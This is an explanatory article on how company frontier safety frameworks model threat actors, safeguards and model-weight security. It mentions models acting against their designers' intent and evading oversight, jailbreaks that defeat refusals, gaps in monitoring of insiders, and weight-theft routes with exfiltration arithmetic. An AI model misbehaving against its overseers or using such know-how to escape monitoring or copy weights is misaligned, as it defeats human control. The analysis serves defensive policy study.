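# How frontier safety frameworks model threat actors: outsiders, insiders, company leaders and governments

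## What a frontier safety framework is and how it describes a threat

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which catastrophic risks it tracks, how it tests its models for them, and what it will do when a model comes too close to causing one. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some companies call their framework a responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework or risk management framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The frameworks began as voluntary promises and now have some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply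 with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the AI Office.

Much of a framework is about people. A developer has to consider who might steal its model, who might use it to do harm, whom it can trust with a less restricted version, and who decides whether to release it. Strangers, employees, executives and governments could each appear in any of these roles, and readers can infer a good deal about the dangers a company has in mind from the roles it gives them.

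### Origin and the twelve frameworks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became the separate organisation METR. Anthropic was the first major AI company to act on it, with version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023. In the announcement, Anthropic (2023) described two sources of catastrophe: deliberate misuse, such as "terrorists or state actors" building bioweapons, and a model acting on its own against its designers' intent. The designers appear only as people whose wishes a model might defy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework later that year.

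The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 turned an experiment at two companies into an industry practice. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish a framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France. Their pledge, which AGORA's database of AI policy documents reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), already mentions both insiders and governments. The signatories promise to invest in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also count their home governments among the "trusted actors" who may help set risk thresholds and see details that the public does not. The pledge does not address the possibility that a home government is itself the threat.

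Four more companies signed later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), the fullest comparison of the documents, counts twelve developers that had a framework by December 2025. The table lists these developers and the risks that METR finds in each framework. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "by" before a month means that the document came out in that month or earlier.

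| Developer | Framework | Version and date | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.2, 14 May 2025 | CBRN, automated AI research, cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, by December 2025 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment |
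| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By December 2025 | Cyberoffence, AI research, autonomous replication, biological weapons |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By December 2025 | Loss of control, misuse |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | First version, by June 2025 | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By December 2025 | Biological threats, offensive cybersecurity |
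| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | First version, by December 2025 | Malicious use, harmful outputs |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By June 2025 | CBRN, offensive cyber, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By June 2025 | CBRN, offensive cyber, automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | By December 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control |
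| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By December 2025 | Cyber, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, discrimination at scale |

The number depends slightly on what counts as a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sets IBM and Samsung apart. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing when METR compiled the list. The twelve frameworks also differ in kind. Cohere's mainly covers risks to its business customers, such as malware and insecure code, rather than catastrophes such as a pandemic.

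Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Version 2.2 is still the better example of how a framework works, because in it Anthropic explains steps that other companies leave vague.

### From threat model to decision

A frontier safety framework starts with a threat model, an account of how a catastrophe could happen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, traces the method to cybersecurity and national security. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says analysts may start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, and ask how a model could help cause it. Or they may start from something a model can do and project how someone might abuse it. The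 Forum recommends doing both. It also notes that AI developers pay more attention to deliberate misuse than aviation does, where the main worry is unintended failure. The choice of adversary therefore matters more in these frameworks than in the industries they borrow from.

The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which an AI model would make the catastrophe markedly more likely. OpenAI has two thresholds for each risk it tracks. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

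The next step is to evaluate the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires a full round of tests when a model represents a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods have accumulated. Anthropic tests versions without refusal training because it assumes an attacker may trick the model out of its refusals or steal the weights. The testers have the resources a realistic attacker would have. If they cannot show that the model is safely below the threshold, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed it.

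Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards of two main kinds, which Stelling and colleagues call containment measures and deployment measures. Containment measures stop anyone from taking the model, and deployment measures stop people from misusing the deployed model. Deployment measures depend on containment because someone who has a copy of the weights can remove the refusals and turn off the monitoring.

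The last step is to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether the company may release the model or continue training it. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member charged with reducing catastrophic risk, make this decision. If they decide to proceed, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, before acting. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who has the final word or a veto at most of the twelve companies.

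METR finds that all twelve frameworks include some form of deployment safeguard, eleven include security for model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. The three without capability thresholds are from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

People therefore appear at the start of a framework as adversaries whom the developer tries to anticipate, and at the end as officials whose judgement the framework depends on. The officials also help choose the adversaries. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. This arrangement is sensible in most respects, but the people who approve the threat models are unlikely to be listed in them as dangerous actors.

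### The parts of a threat model

Anthropic breaks a threat model into "actors (if relevant), attack pathways, model capability bottlenecks, and types of harms", or more simply, the actor, the route, the capability and the harm. A simple case, and the most central one in most frameworks, is a novice who wants a biological weapon.

The actor is a person with a basic scientific education, perhaps an undergraduate degree, who has money and up to a year to spend but no specialist training. The route is the developer's public chatbot, whose refusals the novice has to get around. The capability is the help the model can provide where such a person would otherwise get stuck. The harm is an attack with a weapon that few people could have made before. Anthropic's threshold, CBRN-3, is based on uplift, the difference between what this person could achieve with full access to the model and what they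 could achieve with the online resources of 2023. OpenAI uses a similar test with the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic admits that the comparison is hard to make in practice, so tests can only approximate the threshold.

Changing the actor or the route changes the capability of concern or the main defence. If the actor is a moderately resourced state programme instead of a novice, the capability that matters is much rarer. Anthropic's next threshold, CBRN-4, covers models that could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons team. If the actor is still a novice but gets the model's weights from a criminal group that stole them, refusals no longer matter and computer security becomes the main defence.

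If the same novice worked for the developer and their job gave them access to an internal version of the model without refusal training, they would not need to trick the model or steal anything. The capability and the harm would be the same as before, but the safeguards the developer built for its public product would do nothing to stop this person.

An actor thus has at least two properties that matter, ability and position. The frameworks describe ability with some care. Microsoft distinguishes an expert with PhD-level education from someone with a general science background, Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", and Amazon asks whether its model would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. None of these descriptions depends on whether the person is inside or outside the company. The developers consider position mostly when they discuss theft of the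 weights.

The words "if relevant" in Anthropic's formula allow for threat models that need no human adversary. In these, the harm would come from the model pursuing its own aims or from AI research that runs faster than anyone can supervise. Such threats make up a large part of several frameworks. They are separate from deliberate human harm, but the two overlap when a person sets a model to work on research that ought not to happen.

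### Actors and the parts they can play

An outsider is a threat actor with no position at the developer, such as a customer, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. An insider is anyone whose job or contract gives them access to the developer's systems. Executives are insiders by this definition, but they need a separate term because they are usually in charge of the controls that restrain ordinary employees. Leadership here means the executives and directors who make or oversee the decisions a framework governs. A government customer is a state body that buys or uses a developer's models. The same government may also regulate the developer, and a rival government may be trying to break into it.

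Any of these actors can have any of four roles in a framework. A weight thief steals a copy of the model's weights. A misuser uses a model to cause harm, and may be a paying customer, a staff member or someone with a stolen copy. A trusted user gets a model with fewer safeguards in return for being vetted or monitored. A decision-maker sets the thresholds, judges the evidence or approves the release.

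The same kind of person can have several roles in a framework. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework puts the company's own staff in all four. It lists "internal employees" among the groups against whom Anthropic must protect the weights of a model that needs ASL-3, its third level of safeguards. The passage on safe use covers employees as "internal users", alongside customers. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic accepts access controls and monitoring in place of the intensive adversarial testing it demands for public systems. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions. Asking whether a framework "covers insiders" is therefore useful only if the question specifies their role.

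The line between inside and outside holds up well for most people and badly for a few.

- **A contractor** who works on the developer's systems is an insider, since the contract gives the access. Anthropic's phrase "internal employees" may or may not take in such a person, and version 2.2 has no definition that settles it.
- **A cloud provider's engineer** draws a salary from another company but may administer the machines on which the weights sit. Where the job reaches the developer's systems, the engineer is an insider in the sense that matters for theft. Anthropic approaches the problem by place: it has to document that its standards hold in a partner's environment too. California's law avoids the difficulty by asking for protection of unreleased weights against "internal or external parties".
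- **An employee who works for a foreign state** has an insider's access and an outsider's purpose and backing. Anthropic calls this a state-compromised insider and treats the case separately from ordinary staff.
- **A chief executive who orders a private version of a model**, trained to serve personal ends, steals nothing, because the order carries the company's authority. This is a possible misuser who is also the decision-maker, and the definitions above put the case under leadership for that reason.
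- **A ministry with its own model** is a government customer if a developer supplied the model, even when it runs on the ministry's own servers and out of the developer's sight. If the ministry trained the model itself, it is a developer, and no company's framework applies to it.

### How to read an absence

A framework may leave an actor out in three ways, and the difference affects how much a reader can conclude.

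The clearest way to leave an actor out of a framework is express exclusion, where the developer states that the actor is out of scope, often with a reason that outsiders can examine. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from what its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The public wording shows that Anthropic considered these insiders and that it widened the exclusion.

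Referral means that the developer deals with an actor or a harm under another policy. Anthropic states in version 2.2 that it also cares about risks that are not catastrophic, and it refers misinformation, incitement to violence and fraud to its Usage Policy, the rules for people who use its products. A threat model that omits political propagandists therefore doesn't show that the company ignores propaganda, since the Usage Policy may cover it. But a usage policy is written for a product's users, so it is poorly suited to constraining the company's leaders, who write the rules and can change them.

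Persuasion is hard to classify. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its framework but expressly excluded it from the second, on the ground that persuasion risks do not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi quotes and rejects this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now handle persuasion through its usage restrictions or leave it to society and regulators, which would make it a referral as well as an exclusion. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it did not yet understand persuasive models well enough to make commitments about them, while Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation as a risk in its own right. A government or party leader who wanted to sway a population with a model would therefore fall within Google DeepMind's threat model but outside the other two, although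 none of the companies had made a decision about governments or party leaders.

A framework is hardest to interpret when it doesn't mention an actor at all. The developer may never have thought of the actor, may have preferred not to mention it, or may believe that general wording already covers it. OpenAI defines its novice as "anyone" with a basic relevant technical background, which taken literally includes an OpenAI employee. One way to judge whether OpenAI had employees in mind is to look at the safeguards. If every measure against misuse acts on customer accounts, then "anyone" means customers in practice. An omission is also more informative in a list than in a general phrase. If a company lists seven kinds of attacker and leaves out an eighth, readers have reason to ask why, whereas the phrase "malicious actors" gives them almost no evidence either way.

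In the passage that METR reproduces, Google DeepMind describes its machine-learning risk as the *misuse* of models that can speed up AI progress, resulting in the unsafe attainment or spread of other powerful models. The definition does not specify who the misuser would be. It could be a thief with a stolen copy or a rival laboratory. It could also be a team inside Google that pushed ahead too fast, since few organisations are better placed to use such a model for AI research than the one that built it.

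## The outside user as the standard misuser

The research section of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) warns that powerful models could spread if "external threat actors" misused a model that speeds up AI research. A team inside Google would also be well placed to misuse such a model, but the warning is about outsiders. The framework describes the other dangers of faster research in different terms: developers might deploy more AI in riskier ways, or human control over the models might weaken.

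Other developers take a similar approach to misuse. They rarely say whether the misuser is inside or outside the company, but their safeguards mostly act on outsiders.

### Whom the thresholds describe

The companies agree most closely about biological weapons. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, compares the thresholds of six member companies and finds small variations on the question of whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum calls this the "non-expert uplift" threshold. The companies fully agree only on the need to measure uplift for low-skilled actors. Several also set thresholds for trained biologists, and Anthropic has one for state programmes.

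OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a novice similar to the one in Anthropic's CBRN-3. Its High biological threshold concerns "novice" actors who could create known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI expects the resulting harm to be more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups. This wording could cover OpenAI's own employees, but the framework requires the threshold's safeguards against misuse only before *external* deployment, so in practice the novice is a customer.

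Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) considers a wider range of people, including both state and non-state actors, and separates low-skill from high-skill ones. In its biological scenarios, small cells with little or moderate skill succeed at complex laboratory work, while well-resourced experts scale up a known agent or develop a new one. Meta doesn't say whether these people are inside or outside the company, but its remedies strongly suggest that they are outside. If a model poses a High risk, Meta keeps it unreleased and limits access to a core research team. If the risk is Critical and Meta cannot reduce it, the company stops development and limits access to a small number of experts. These restrictions prevent misuse only if the people who still have access are trustworthy.

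The table covers the nine frameworks that have capability thresholds. Most of the companies do not specify how the misuser gets access, so the last column is based on the safeguards they attach to their thresholds. The wording for Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and G42 comes from METR.

| Developer | Actor | Assumed skill | Assumed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | Individuals or groups with funds and up to a year | Basic science or engineering background | Public system, most likely through a jailbreak |
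| OpenAI (High) | "Novice" for biology; unspecified for cyber | Basic technical background for biology; unspecified for cyber | Externally deployed model |
| Google | Low to medium resourced actors for CBRN; unspecified for cyber and manipulation | Unspecified | Externally deployed model or stolen copy |
| Meta | Small cells and well-resourced groups for biology; unspecified for cyber | Low to high for biology; unspecified for cyber | Released model |
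| Microsoft (High) | An "actor" | PhD level for novel CBRN weapons, science education for known ones; low to medium for cyber | Deployed model |
| Amazon | "Malicious actors" | Non-expert for CBRN; undergraduate level for cyber | Deployed model, including one that a customer has fine-tuned |
| xAI | A "bad actor" | Unspecified | Queries to a deployed model |
| Magic | A "malicious actor" | Non-expert or expert for biology; talented undergraduate or expert for cyber | Widely available model |
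| G42 | An individual for biology; unspecified for cyber | Introductory biology | Product deployed outside the company |

Cyber thresholds are less specific about the attacker. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, regardless of who would run them. Meta's scenarios don't describe the attacker either, but in them a break-in or scam costs significantly less than the same service on the black market, which suggests a criminal buyer. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, is unusually specific. One of its examples is a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

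xAI sets a numerical limit where others describe an actor. Its models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, whoever asks them. The three companies without capability thresholds offer even less detail. NVIDIA restricts the fine-tuning that could strip a model of its refusals, Cohere filters and reviews outputs, and Naver gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse. In the passages that METR compares, none of the three ties misuse to a level of skill.

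G42 intends its deployment safeguards for "products deployed externally" and assumes that nobody has breached the security of its development environment. Anthropic's deployment standards, by contrast, also cover its employees, and Magic notes that automated detection of misuse "may also apply for internal usage".

The thresholds for AI research do mention employees, but as a way to measure what the model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google may likewise judge its models by how much they speed up its own research, because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into such work. These thresholds assume that staff will use the model heavily, but OpenAI's guideline for High self-improvement calls only for security controls, not safeguards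 against misuse.

### Why the novice comes first

The argument for focusing on novices is that a model could give them more uplift than it would give experts. A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen adds little for a state laboratory that can already make one, but it could greatly help someone with a science degree and no experience of weapons by supplying the specialist knowledge and troubleshooting they lack.

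Far more people have a science degree than could run a weapons programme. Anthropic justifies CBRN-3 by arguing that the capability could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause such damage, and that there is no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. In its change log for version 2.2, Anthropic adds that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. It considers such access more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's refusals across many requests, than from theft.

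A simple formula captures the argument:

*extra expected harm = people with access × share who would attempt an attack × increase in their chance of success × damage*

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the first term matters. Suppose one person in a million would try to build a weapon. A public model with 100 million users would reach about 100 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would expect to have 0.005, a ratio of 20,000 to one. If public safeguards blocked 99.9 per cent of the outside attempts, the expected number of outsiders who get through would fall to 0.1, and the ratio to 20 to one. The case for concentrating on outsiders is therefore strongest while public safeguards are weak. It also assumes that employees are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack, which may be false if a hostile group recruits employees or places its own people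 in the company.

Developers build their tests around the same outsider. OpenAI tries to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of a model by using the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. Its biological tests follow the making of a weapon through five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The Frontier Model Forum recommends uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people at a task, to find out whether non-experts could use it to solve problems in a laboratory procedure. The employees who run OpenAI's tests have access to a model this compliant as part of their job, while an outsider would need a jailbreak or a stolen copy to get one.

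The assumed actor also affects how well a company protects its model weights. RAND, a research institute, grades the security of weights from level 1 to level 5. Google recommends only level 2 for a model that reaches its CBRN threshold, partly because the actors who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be skilled at stealing it. But a skilled thief could publish the weights or pass them to a weaker group, and Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging.

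The Forum acknowledges several weaknesses in the uplift test. Companies qualify uplift with words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which have no precise meaning, so each developer has to use its own judgement. Developers also haven't settled on a baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI use fixed years, 2023 and 2021 respectively, while Amazon and Meta use the resources available at the time. A fixed year prevents a model from looking harmless merely because everyday tools have improved too, but the comparison may become less useful as the world changes.

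A person who knows how to make a pathogen still needs a laboratory and materials, so the Forum suggests using the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further study or stronger safeguards. This qualifies the claim that novices are the greatest danger, because they lack more than knowledge and a model's instructions cannot supply the rest.

The argument is also weaker when a model replaces labour instead of supplying knowledge. Teaching helps untrained people most, but automation also helps skilled people. A professional hacker, for example, can attack many more targets with an automated assistant. In AI research, Google worries about an actor with "adequate computational resources" who gains unrestricted access to a model that can replace whole research teams, so a test based on a novice with a laptop would model the wrong actor.

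### The malicious user and the misaligned model

OpenAI selects safeguards by asking how a harm could happen, and it considers "two of the main ways" separately. A malicious user could use the model to cause severe harm, or a misaligned model, one that does not behave as people intend, could cause it on its own. OpenAI's examples of malicious users are professional hackers who automate their attacks and terrorists who consult a model to fix problems with a biological weapon.

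The division is useful because the two dangers call for different evidence. To show that a model is safe from its own misalignment, OpenAI may argue that the model:

- cannot carry out the harmful task by itself;
- reliably applies human values;
- follows instructions that rule out severe harm;
- works under oversight that would catch harmful actions;
- has no channel through which it could do the damage.

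Limits on internet access and credentials support the last claim. They would do little about a terrorist who needs only a written answer.

For the High cyber threshold, OpenAI treats the user as the threat in external deployment, where it requires safeguards against misuse, and the model as the threat in large-scale internal deployment, where it requires safeguards against misalignment. Google makes a similar assumption about models that speed up AI research. It suggests testing whether "external threat actors or the model in question" could get around the safeguards.

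Neither protections against misalignment nor OpenAI's misuse safeguards are aimed mainly at an employee who deliberately misuses an obedient model. The model isn't misaligned, since it does what an authorised person tells it, and the misuse safeguards mostly address other kinds of user. Some protections against misalignment might still help. A model that reliably applied human values would refuse a harmful order from anyone, and a log that nobody can edit would record the employee's actions along with the model's. These benefits are incidental, however, and the employee might be able to remove the model's refusals or switch off the log.

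OpenAI does not claim that its pair is complete. It analyses security threats separately, and it recognises that an adversary could subvert a model and make it act harmfully, which makes the distinction between user and model less clear. OpenAI also states that its approach to Critical capabilities must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". This passage covers internal misusers only at the Critical level, for which OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards in April 2025.

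### Robustness, monitoring and trust

To show that a model is safe from malicious users, OpenAI must address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims: robustness, usage monitoring or trust-based access. Each claim depends to some degree on the developer itself not being the threat.

**Robustness** means that users cannot get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI may train the model to refuse harmful requests, make it resistant to jailbreaks or remove dangerous knowledge from it. Refusals offer little protection against the developer, which can train a version without them and does so for its own tests. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, however, makes the model less useful to malicious employees as well as malicious customers. An employee with enough access could restore the knowledge through further training, but this would take more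 effort than opening an unrestricted version.

**Usage monitoring** applies when the model does help with a harmful task. Automated systems and human reviewers must stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. They can block a response, ban an account or alert the police. A company could monitor its employees' use of a model in the same way. But employees design the filters, read the alerts and decide whom to ban, so monitoring works against staff only if the person under suspicion can't control how the company responds.

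**Trust-based access** is the claim that the people who receive access will not use it to cause severe harm. Employees could count as such people, but most of OpenAI's examples are commercial, including established customer relationships, identity checks and measures to stop banned users from returning under new names. This claim depends most heavily on the developer, because the developer decides whom to trust, and it is the hardest to test. OpenAI lists seven ways to measure robustness and monitoring, such as rewards for people who find jailbreaks, but only one for trust, which is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse.

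Trusted access relaxes a model's safeguards only for selected users, because a single set of restrictions cannot suit everyone. A model's ability to find flaws in software is useful to the people who repair them, and its ability to provide information about pathogens is useful to vaccine researchers. If the developer blocks these capabilities for everyone, these users lose them too.

Developers apply the principle in different ways. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires the company to set criteria for trusted users and show that other controls provide "equivalent levels of assurance". It suggests combining vetting, secure access, monitoring, record-keeping and incident response plans. OpenAI may vary usage limits, access to fine-tuning and even the release of weights from one actor to another. Microsoft uses trusted users partly to learn how a new model performs before general release. Google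 includes user verification among its possible safeguards and accepts that a small private deployment may pose much less risk than a public one, but it doesn't set out a separate scheme for trusted users.

Vetting has to replace some of the protection that refusals would have given. A laboratory that passes an identity check may still employ someone with bad intentions, just as an AI company may. Anthropic's requirement for equivalent assurance is helpful because a good reputation alone does not satisfy it. Access controls and monitoring still apply after a user passes the check.

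### The same request from three people

Suppose a model has crossed OpenAI's High biological threshold, and someone asks it why a dangerous pathogen keeps dying in culture and how to fix the procedure. The effect of the safeguards depends on who is asking.

An anonymous customer faces most of the developer's safeguards. The public model should refuse dangerous requests, and a filter may block the answer if it doesn't. If the customer finds a jailbreak, monitoring should detect the exchange, and the developer can then close the account, fix the weakness and contact the police. Identity checks make it harder to return under another name. Anthropic's standard is that realistic attackers should be highly unlikely to extract dangerous help *consistently*, which leaves room for occasional failures. One useful answer might not be enough to build a weapon.

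A vetted laboratory that studies vaccines may receive a full answer because the developer has relaxed the refusals for it. The main safeguards are the prior vetting, controls on who can use the laboratory's account, and records linking each request to a person. Monitoring is less informative than for the anonymous customer, because the question is suspicious from a stranger but could be routine from a laboratory. A reviewer would have to notice something else, such as work on a pathogen that the laboratory never mentioned.

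**A staff member with an unrestricted model** also gets an answer, since this version has no refusals to overcome. Employment takes the place of customer vetting, and the remaining safeguards are any limits on who can use the unrestricted version and any monitoring of that use. Anthropic requires both for internal use. OpenAI's misuse guideline for this threshold takes effect only before external deployment, although its separate security rules require the company to limit and log employees' access to models.

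The person with the fewest restrictions is not necessarily the most dangerous. A member of an AI company's staff may have no laboratory, while a vetted scientist has the equipment and skill to act on a model's answer immediately. In this example, the physical difficulty of making a weapon is a stronger safeguard against the staff member than the framework is.

That protection disappears if the request is for an attack on widely used software. The anonymous customer would still have to defeat the refusals and avoid detection, but the staff member could start the attack from work, with no refusals and no customer account for the company to close.

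## Employees as possible thieves of model weights

Developers are more willing to treat their employees as possible thieves of a model than as possible misusers of it. An OpenAI employee who tried to copy a model and take it home would face security rules that the company wrote to protect against "external and internal adversaries", but one who asked an unrestricted model a dangerous question would face few obstacles designed to prevent that.

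Model weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to train and cheap to run. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy could run it for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

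At the Seoul summit, companies promised to guard unreleased model weights against their own staff, and nearly all the frameworks include some security for weights. But "security" can mean anything from a password policy to a guard who watches everyone in the server room. RAND's scheme helps readers judge how much protection a company is promising, and Google uses it by name.

### Attacker classes and security levels

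RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two specialists in insider threats. It divided attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The experts helped estimate how feasible each method was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. RAND assigned each defence to a level by identifying the weakest class that could plausibly use the method the defence blocks. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

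| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Basic access limits and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Individual hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Stricter access limits and logs, but no insiders in the threat model |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Insider threat programme, restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people |
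| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions in their standard operations (OC4) | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Advanced insider programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations (OC5) | A handful of operations | Supervised access for everyone |

RAND presents the measures as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a compliance standard. In 2024, it considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology.

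RAND first includes insiders in its threat model at SL3. It explicitly excludes them at SL2, even though it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore fully meet SL2 without preparing for theft by its own employees.

RAND puts a disgruntled employee in the same class as a famous criminal gang because the two cost about the same to defend against, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. SL3 combines both sets of measures.

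The grouping is practical but can mislead, because RAND combines several properties of an attacker, including money, expertise, staff and existing access to the organisation, into a single scale. A criminal gang reaches OC3 through its money and skill, while an employee may reach it through access alone. A company that thinks of OC3 as a level of skill will overlook employees whose access lets them steal model weights without any hacking experience.

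### How an employee becomes a thief

Some of the methods on RAND's list work on people instead of machines. An attacker can bribe an employee, threaten one, or train someone to get a job at the company. RAND illustrates these methods with cases from espionage, where the record is much longer than in AI:

- Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Her recruiters drew on her opposition to US policy in Central America.
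- Robert Hanssen, an FBI official, claimed that he spied purely for money.
- Marcus Klingberg passed information about Israeli research on chemical and biological weapons to the Soviet Union while he was deputy head of the institute that did the work.

According to RAND, a recruiter working for a hostile power can pretend to be almost anyone and choose a story that suits the employee's convictions. The recruiter might tell an employee who wants more openness that the files will serve the public, or tell one who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the plan will slow it down. A company that looks only for greed or resentment would miss employees recruited in these ways.

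A recruiter can also start by asking an employee for a small favour, such as copying a harmless-looking file. This breaks a rule, so the recruiter can then threaten to report the employee unless they do more. Getting the attacker's own candidate hired takes longer, but a well-resourced attacker can train people before choosing a target because many companies select candidates by similar criteria. This is partly why RAND adds further measures against insiders at levels above SL3.

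Many employees who endanger a company's security mean no harm. For example, outside attackers breached the password manager LastPass by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years, but the employee had not installed it.

Insider controls are useful even to a company that trusts its staff. If an employee's account cannot copy the weights, a bribed employee, a blackmailed one and a hacker with a stolen password all face the same barrier. RAND says of Security Level 3 (SL3) that reducing the risk from insiders also protects a company from outsiders who pose as insiders.

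### What changes at SL3

At SL2, a company encrypts the weights, keeps them on servers, requires staff to log in with a hardware security key and records every sensitive interaction. However, the whole relevant development team may have access, and researchers may make further copies within the company's network if each copy has the same protection. An employee who wanted to steal the weights could therefore start with an authorized copy.

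At SL3, RAND no longer allows even authorised users to read the weights directly. They have to work through an interface that makes copying difficult. The interface might offer only a few functions that the security team has checked, such as sending the model text and receiving its answer. It might instead let researchers run any code they like but limit how much data comes out. Or the researchers might work freely in a room with no network connection and no way to carry storage devices in or out.

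RAND would also allow only up to 100 people to use the interface with limited output, 50 to work in the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code, and nobody would have permanent access.

The output limit works because weights are large. RAND notes that some frontier models already take up a terabyte or more. One of its examples limits a server to 400 kilobytes of output an hour, and another gives each approved researcher a gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. A thief may not need the whole file, because a compressed version or part of a model can still be useful. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size.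 For a model of one terabyte, these figures give the following times:

| Limit | Time to copy the full terabyte | Time to copy a useful 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 kilobytes an hour | About 285 years | About 29 years |
| One researcher at a gigabyte a month | About 83 years | About 8 years |
| Fifty researchers at a gigabyte a month each | 20 months | 2 months |

The last row is an extreme case because it assumes that everyone with an account conspires or that a hacker controls all the accounts. Still, it suggests that a company should limit total output as well as setting individual quotas. RAND suggests limiting the total to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, a single researcher who used the full monthly quota would exceed that limit.

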